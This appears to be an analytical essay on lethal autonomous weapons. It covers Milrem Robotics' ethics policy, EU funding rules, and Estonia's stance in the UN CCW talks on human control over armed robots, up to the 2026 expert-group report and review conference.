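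Milrem Robotics' *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions*, which was online by May 2024, draws mainly on the work of the European Commission's expert group on AI. It rests on five principles: trustworthiness, quality of life and sustainability, meaningful human control, ethical partnerships, and the commitment of all stakeholders. "Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' phrase. If Milrem means it as they do, the company has to care about screen quality, workload and what the software doesn't show the operator, as well as who pulls the trigger.

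It is less clear whether Milrem has procedures to enforce its principles. There is no obvious public evidence that an ethics committee reviews each project or that the company's contracts include a standard clause on autonomous weapons. QinetiQ, by comparison, told PAX that its ethics committee had drawn up its policy and that its main board had approved it.

Publishing the text of a standard contract clause would do more to settle the question of partners and buyers than another interview with Milrem's chief executive. Milrem could answer that arms contracts are confidential, but the standard text would reveal nothing about any customer. Its contracts may already include such clauses, and it could also argue that a company of its size needs less bureaucracy than a much larger one.

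### Campaigners since 2019

There does not seem to be a later assessment of Milrem by a campaign group that is as detailed as the one in *Slippery Slope*. PAX has since turned to larger companies, and in July 2026 it published *When algorithms go to war*, a joint study with Privacy International. One of its key findings is that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". The study profiles chip makers such as Nvidia, technology giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, the newer defence firms Anduril and Palantir, and the five largest arms producers. The two groups deliberately weighted the selection towards the biggest companies, and Milrem is not on their list. The finding is therefore not evidence that Milrem has broken its word, but it is a reason not to treat any company's voluntary promise as permanent. The two groups want binding rules for both states and companies.

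They also argue that AI systems that support targeting decisions speed up attacks so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible, a claim that bears more directly on an armed THeMIS. On this view, it would not be enough for HITROLE's operator to fire the gun after the software had found and ranked the targets. This seems too strong as a general claim, since software that highlights one lorry on an empty road leaves the operator plenty of time to think. The claim is much more convincing when one person has several armed vehicles and a queue of suggested targets. Either way, Milrem might not earn PAX's top rating today by saying only who fires the gun.

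### The conditions on EU money

Milrem's robots have also been central to the Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS), a project that aimed to develop a standard unmanned ground system for Europe. Article 10 of Regulation 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund for research of this kind, now bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human ..." over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

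This is stricter than Milrem's promise in one respect, because it covers the selection of targets as well as the attack. It is fairly permissive in others, since it does not cover weapons that strike only drones or other machines. It also requires only the *possibility* of human control, so a developer might argue that a gun with both a supervised mode and a fully automatic one meets the requirement.

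The rule did not apply to the original iMUGS, which received funding from an earlier EU programme that excluded only weapons already prohibited by international law. The follow-on project, iMUGS2, receives funding from the European Defence Fund, so the rule applies to it.

It probably would not have changed much in the first project. The partners created a common architecture for vehicles, communications, sensors, payloads and algorithms, and held their final demonstration in Spain in May 2023, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ansi Arumeel to join Milrem Robotics' team as COO*. At an earlier demonstration in Belgium, Milrem presented the THeMIS Observe, a reconnaissance version with a camera, a radar and acoustic sensors that detect gunshots. Milrem said users could add a light remote weapon, according to New Atlas' *Unmanned combat robot disarmed for reconnaissance duties*. Milrem's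 Jüri Pajuste said the sensors would let a unit react faster to targets.

That vehicle was not a lethal autonomous weapon. However, the exclusion covers what the EU pays to develop and does not clearly cover how the results are used afterwards. A company or an army could combine navigation and sensor software from an EU project with automatic firing software that it had paid for elsewhere. The Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam research group critical of the arms trade, argued in a 2022 report that the ethical checks on EU arms funding fell short of basic standards. Better checks would help with the funded work, but controlling later use would require conditions on what companies and armies may do with the results.

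## Estonia's position in the UN talks

Only states can write conditions on armed robots into international law. Estonia, Milrem's home state, has mostly argued that existing law is enough. It explained why in a short statement to the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons in March 2019.

### The argument of March 2019

Estonia (2019) began on common ground: humans must keep ultimate control over the use of force in war, and responsibility for it.

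It then denied that international law has a separate rule requiring human control. On this view, control is a practical means of ensuring that force complies with the law. People must therefore exercise whatever control the law's other rules require in practice, and the amount depends on the weapon and where it is used.

Much of the dispute with campaigners is over this step in the argument. If control is only a means, better software could reduce how much is needed, perhaps to none at the moment of firing. Estonia did not draw that conclusion, and it may have meant "ultimate control" to rule it out, but its reasoning allows it.

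Estonia then replied to the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate because a machine cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or weigh harm to civilians. It said this claim was puzzling, since weapons have no legal duties: "International law speaks to States and humans, not to instruments of warfare." A rifle cannot recognise a civilian either. The test is whether an operator can use the weapon in line with international humanitarian law, and a state must establish this before deploying it.

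Commanders and operators have their own duty to rely on autonomous functions only if they are confident that the system, in the situation at hand, would not cause breaches of the law or other unintended consequences. An operator with no idea why the software marks certain people as targets could hardly have that confidence.

Finally, Estonia argued that control is the sum of many human acts, none of which has to be sufficient alone. It pointed to an Australian paper describing such a "system of control". According to Idarand's *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the Estonian view covers a weapon's whole life, from design and production through use and upgrades to decommissioning. This is reasonable, because an operator has little control over a badly tested weapon. But Estonia gave no method for deciding when these acts add up to enough control, so a state might count months of factory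 testing in place of a decision about the person being targeted.

At the same meeting, Estonia said it was "not convinced" of the need for a new binding treaty (Kayser and Beck 2019, *Convergence*). It conceded that autonomous functions could make the law harder to interpret. It supported something like a political declaration affirming that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that states should check whether the weapons they develop or buy can be used lawfully.

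### Classifying functions instead of machines

Estonia had already submitted a joint paper with Finland on categorising lethal autonomous weapons in August 2018, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Idarand cites the paper for the view that the idea of a "fully autonomous weapon system" is irrelevant to describing or regulating these weapons. He does not reproduce its categories, but he explains the approach Estonia took in a statement at the same session. Estonia considered the extent and quality of human involvement and which functions people hand over to the weapon. It treated selecting and engaging targets as the most important functions, ahead of navigation, mobility and data processing.

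On this approach a THeMIS gets a separate answer for each function, and nobody has to decide whether the whole robot counts as "autonomous".

In September 2021 Estonia proposed that the discussion include AI that supplies information about targets to the people who decide. This was less convenient for robot makers, because it would seem to cover target-recognition software like HITROLE's, even though an operator fires the gun. Most definitions cover only weapons that engage targets by themselves, so on this point Estonia was asking for a broader discussion than many of its critics were.

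### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) argues that weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control are unacceptable. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest.

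The moral argument is that a person should decide whether to kill another person. A match between a sensor reading and a stored pattern is not such a decision, even when the target is lawful. Estonia does not answer this argument in its statement, because it treats control only as a way of obeying the law. But the argument will not persuade people who think only the outcome matters, and some of them represent governments whose consent a treaty needs.

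The Red Cross makes the more practical argument that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when or where. By its definition, a person activates such a weapon, but its sensors then trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile". A profile may work tolerably well for a tank but works much worse for people, because their legal protection can depend on differences that a camera may barely detect. The law protects a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

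Human supervision does not necessarily solve the problem. According to ICRC (2019), a paper the Red Cross submitted to the expert group, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working link or physical control to intervene with. Jamming can cut the link, and a fast engagement can leave too little time to intervene.

Campaigners can also question Estonia's approach because it leaves each state to judge its own weapons. According to Kayser and Beck, Austria told the March 2019 meeting that such legal reviews lack common criteria and transparency. Austria agreed with Estonia that legal duties cannot pass to machines, and concluded that states needed a new rule. Estonia is therefore right about whom the law binds, but that does not settle whether the law is sufficient.

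Estonia's best reply is that banning a category of weapon would also prohibit lawful uses. A gun that would endanger civilians in a village may be lawful where there are none, so the rule should apply to how the gun is used. Definitions also become outdated quickly. Idarand adds that it is very hard to tell after a strike whether a weapon was under remote control or acting by itself, which would make a ban hard to enforce. But it would be just as hard to tell whether a state had kept a voluntary promise.

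Judging case by case seems reasonable for weapons that attack machines. The Red Cross seems to have the better argument about weapons that attack people, because target profiles are worst at capturing the facts that make a person a lawful target.

### Two versions of a THeMIS

A THeMIS whose operator watches the camera picture, chooses a target and fires would pass Estonia's test if the picture, link and gun were good enough for the operator to distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep harm proportionate. The proposed bans would not cover it, because a person selects the target. The two sides could still disagree about an operator who approves a software suggestion every few seconds. Human Rights Watch could say that the operator no longer had meaningful control. Estonia would ask whether the operator could be confident of staying within the law, and at that pace it might well object too.

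Milrem has not announced a version that patrols a road and shoots anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier. Such a robot would be illegal everywhere under the Human Rights Watch and Red Cross proposals, however accurate it was. Under Estonia's test, its legality would depend on the circumstances. Using it near a village would be unlawful, because the commander could not reasonably be confident that it would spare farmers. On a stretch of front that civilians left long ago, the commander might be confident that it would not shoot civilians, but would also need to trust the software to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers. If the software could not do so, Estonia's test would forbid this use too.

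A ban and Estonia's approach therefore agree more often than the diplomatic dispute suggests. The main difference is that a ban decides whether a weapon is acceptable before anyone builds it, while Estonia would leave much of that decision to a commander who already has the robot and may be losing the battle.

### Estonia's record since 2019

Finland, Estonia's partner in the 2018 paper, has since moved further towards a treaty. In December 2021 it was one of 16 states that accused some CCW members of abusing the consensus rule to hold up progress. Estonia was not among the 16 and still held that existing law was comprehensive enough. According to Idarand, it gave the example of cyber operations, which the old rules cover even though their drafters did not know of them.

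In September 2025 a group of 42 states declared that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The list in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) includes Finland, Germany, France, Norway and Sweden, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland. Absence from the list does not prove opposition, since the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks, did not sign either. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty. It is unconfirmed whether Estonia was among them.

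Australia, Canada, the United States and several allies have proposed draft articles that build on existing humanitarian law, an approach that fits Estonia's arguments well. Estonia may have co-sponsored a later version, but this is unconfirmed. Its votes on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, including the vote in October 2026, are also unconfirmed, but they should be easy to check because the UN publishes votes by country.

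No statement by Estonia at the 2026 sessions has been found, but this is weak evidence that Estonia said nothing. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the chair told delegations that the meeting's website would carry only the statements they submitted. He also held several rounds of informal consultations that summer. Estonia sometimes speaks through the European Union, as it partly did in 2019.

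The best-documented version of Estonia's position is the one Idarand described in February 2023. The position may have changed since then, and the government could now accept some of the new binding law it opposed at the time.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries backing the report at 128 and called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

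The report describes the weapons by what they can do. Before the report was adopted, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its main function matters. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

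This description could matter a good deal for a company like Milrem because it is based on what a weapon can do. If a THeMIS could find and shoot targets by itself, it would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its owner kept that mode switched off and an operator fired every shot. It is less clear whether a vehicle would count if it needed only a software update to gain that ability.

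The description also appears to make a large exception for weapons used against a "specific group of targets" picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack. The example given by In den Bosch was a particular formation. If a commander identified one platoon crossing a field and sent a robot against it, the robot might fall outside the description even if it chose which soldier to shoot first. An order to attack any enemy soldier who came down the road would not qualify for the exception, because the robot would be picking its targets from a general class. This is a working description, and states may revise it.

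The rule on human control is close to Estonia's 2019 formula because it also ties control to obeying the law. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the text requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text also specifies how people are to exercise that control and judgement. Many states had made similar arguments, so the similarity does not show that Estonia's statement influenced the drafting.

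At the March 2026 session, the Red Cross said the text should go beyond restating existing law by clarifying it and adding specific measures, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. The final text includes measures to reduce risk, and requires that people can understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This partly addresses the Red Cross's concern about unpredictable weapons. But how far the text should go was disputed until the last week, when one delegation wanted to soften "predictable" and "explainable" with a word such as "adequately", according to another United Nations transcript.

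Under the group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. This is nearly the same as Estonia's test, and the word "transfer" would have covered exports. It is unclear how much of this survived. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

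Some governments accepted the wording only as they interpreted it. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also interpreted the text as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Under this interpretation, an armed robot might be allowed to return fire by itself.

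### Two more years

The CCW's review conference then took up the question in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Austria wanted the conference to order negotiations on a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The conference gave the group two more years to write an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

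Both camps got part of what they wanted. The group now has to produce an instrument rather than only hold more talks, but the result could still be a political declaration like the one Estonia favoured in 2019. Estonia's earlier doubts about a binding treaty were closer to Russia's position than to Finland's, though presumably for very different reasons. Estonia fears falling behind Russia militarily, and a treaty that Russia ignored would increase that risk. But Finland reached the opposite conclusion despite having a much longer border with Russia.

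### Opinion at home, and Milrem's ties to the state

Autonomous weapons have never been a major political issue in Estonia, according to Idarand, whose analysis for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, is the fullest account of the domestic debate. Idarand, who worked for the foreign ministry from 1993 before joining the ICDS, also takes a side in that debate. He argues that a binding treaty is unrealistic and unnecessary, and worries that campaigns and European rules could hold back Estonian defence firms. In 2018 the European Parliament did call for talks on a binding ban, with an 82% majority (PAX, 2019).

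Idarand also reports a survey by the Estonian Military Academy, published in January 2022. In it, 89% of respondents found it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons, and 85% did not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants. Yet 60% accepted the development of armed unmanned ground vehicles under strict rules, and only 20% wanted to ban them.

The question behind the last figure seems to have been about armed ground vehicles in general, including remotely controlled ones, which the campaigners do not propose to ban, so the figure may not show opposition to their treaty. The 89% figure is closer to their concern. Idarand himself warns that answers in such polls depend heavily on wording, and the data behind this one are not public. The academy ran the poll as part of iMUGS, the EU project in which Milrem's robots were central.

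That project is one of several documented ties between Milrem and the Estonian state. The Estonian Defence Forces supervised the first live firing of an armed THeMIS in 2016 and later took armed versions on exercises. The state also licenses Milrem's exports. In 2024 a former top defence official joined the company's board.

None of the available sources shows that these ties shaped Estonia's position at the UN. The board appointment cannot explain the 2019 statement, because it came five years later. There is a plausible motive, since Idarand writes that international rules would affect Estonia's robotics companies, and he interviewed Estonian experts in military AI and robotics who preferred a softer approach. But officials can share an industry's outlook without taking instructions from it, and several countries without a comparable company have made a similar legal argument.

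Milrem's ethics policy is stricter than anything Estonia is known to have proposed for states. As Idarand quotes it, the policy bars Milrem from developing anything that could fire a weapon unless a person has meaningful control over it. A company may prefer even a strict policy of its own to a law, because it can change the policy itself.
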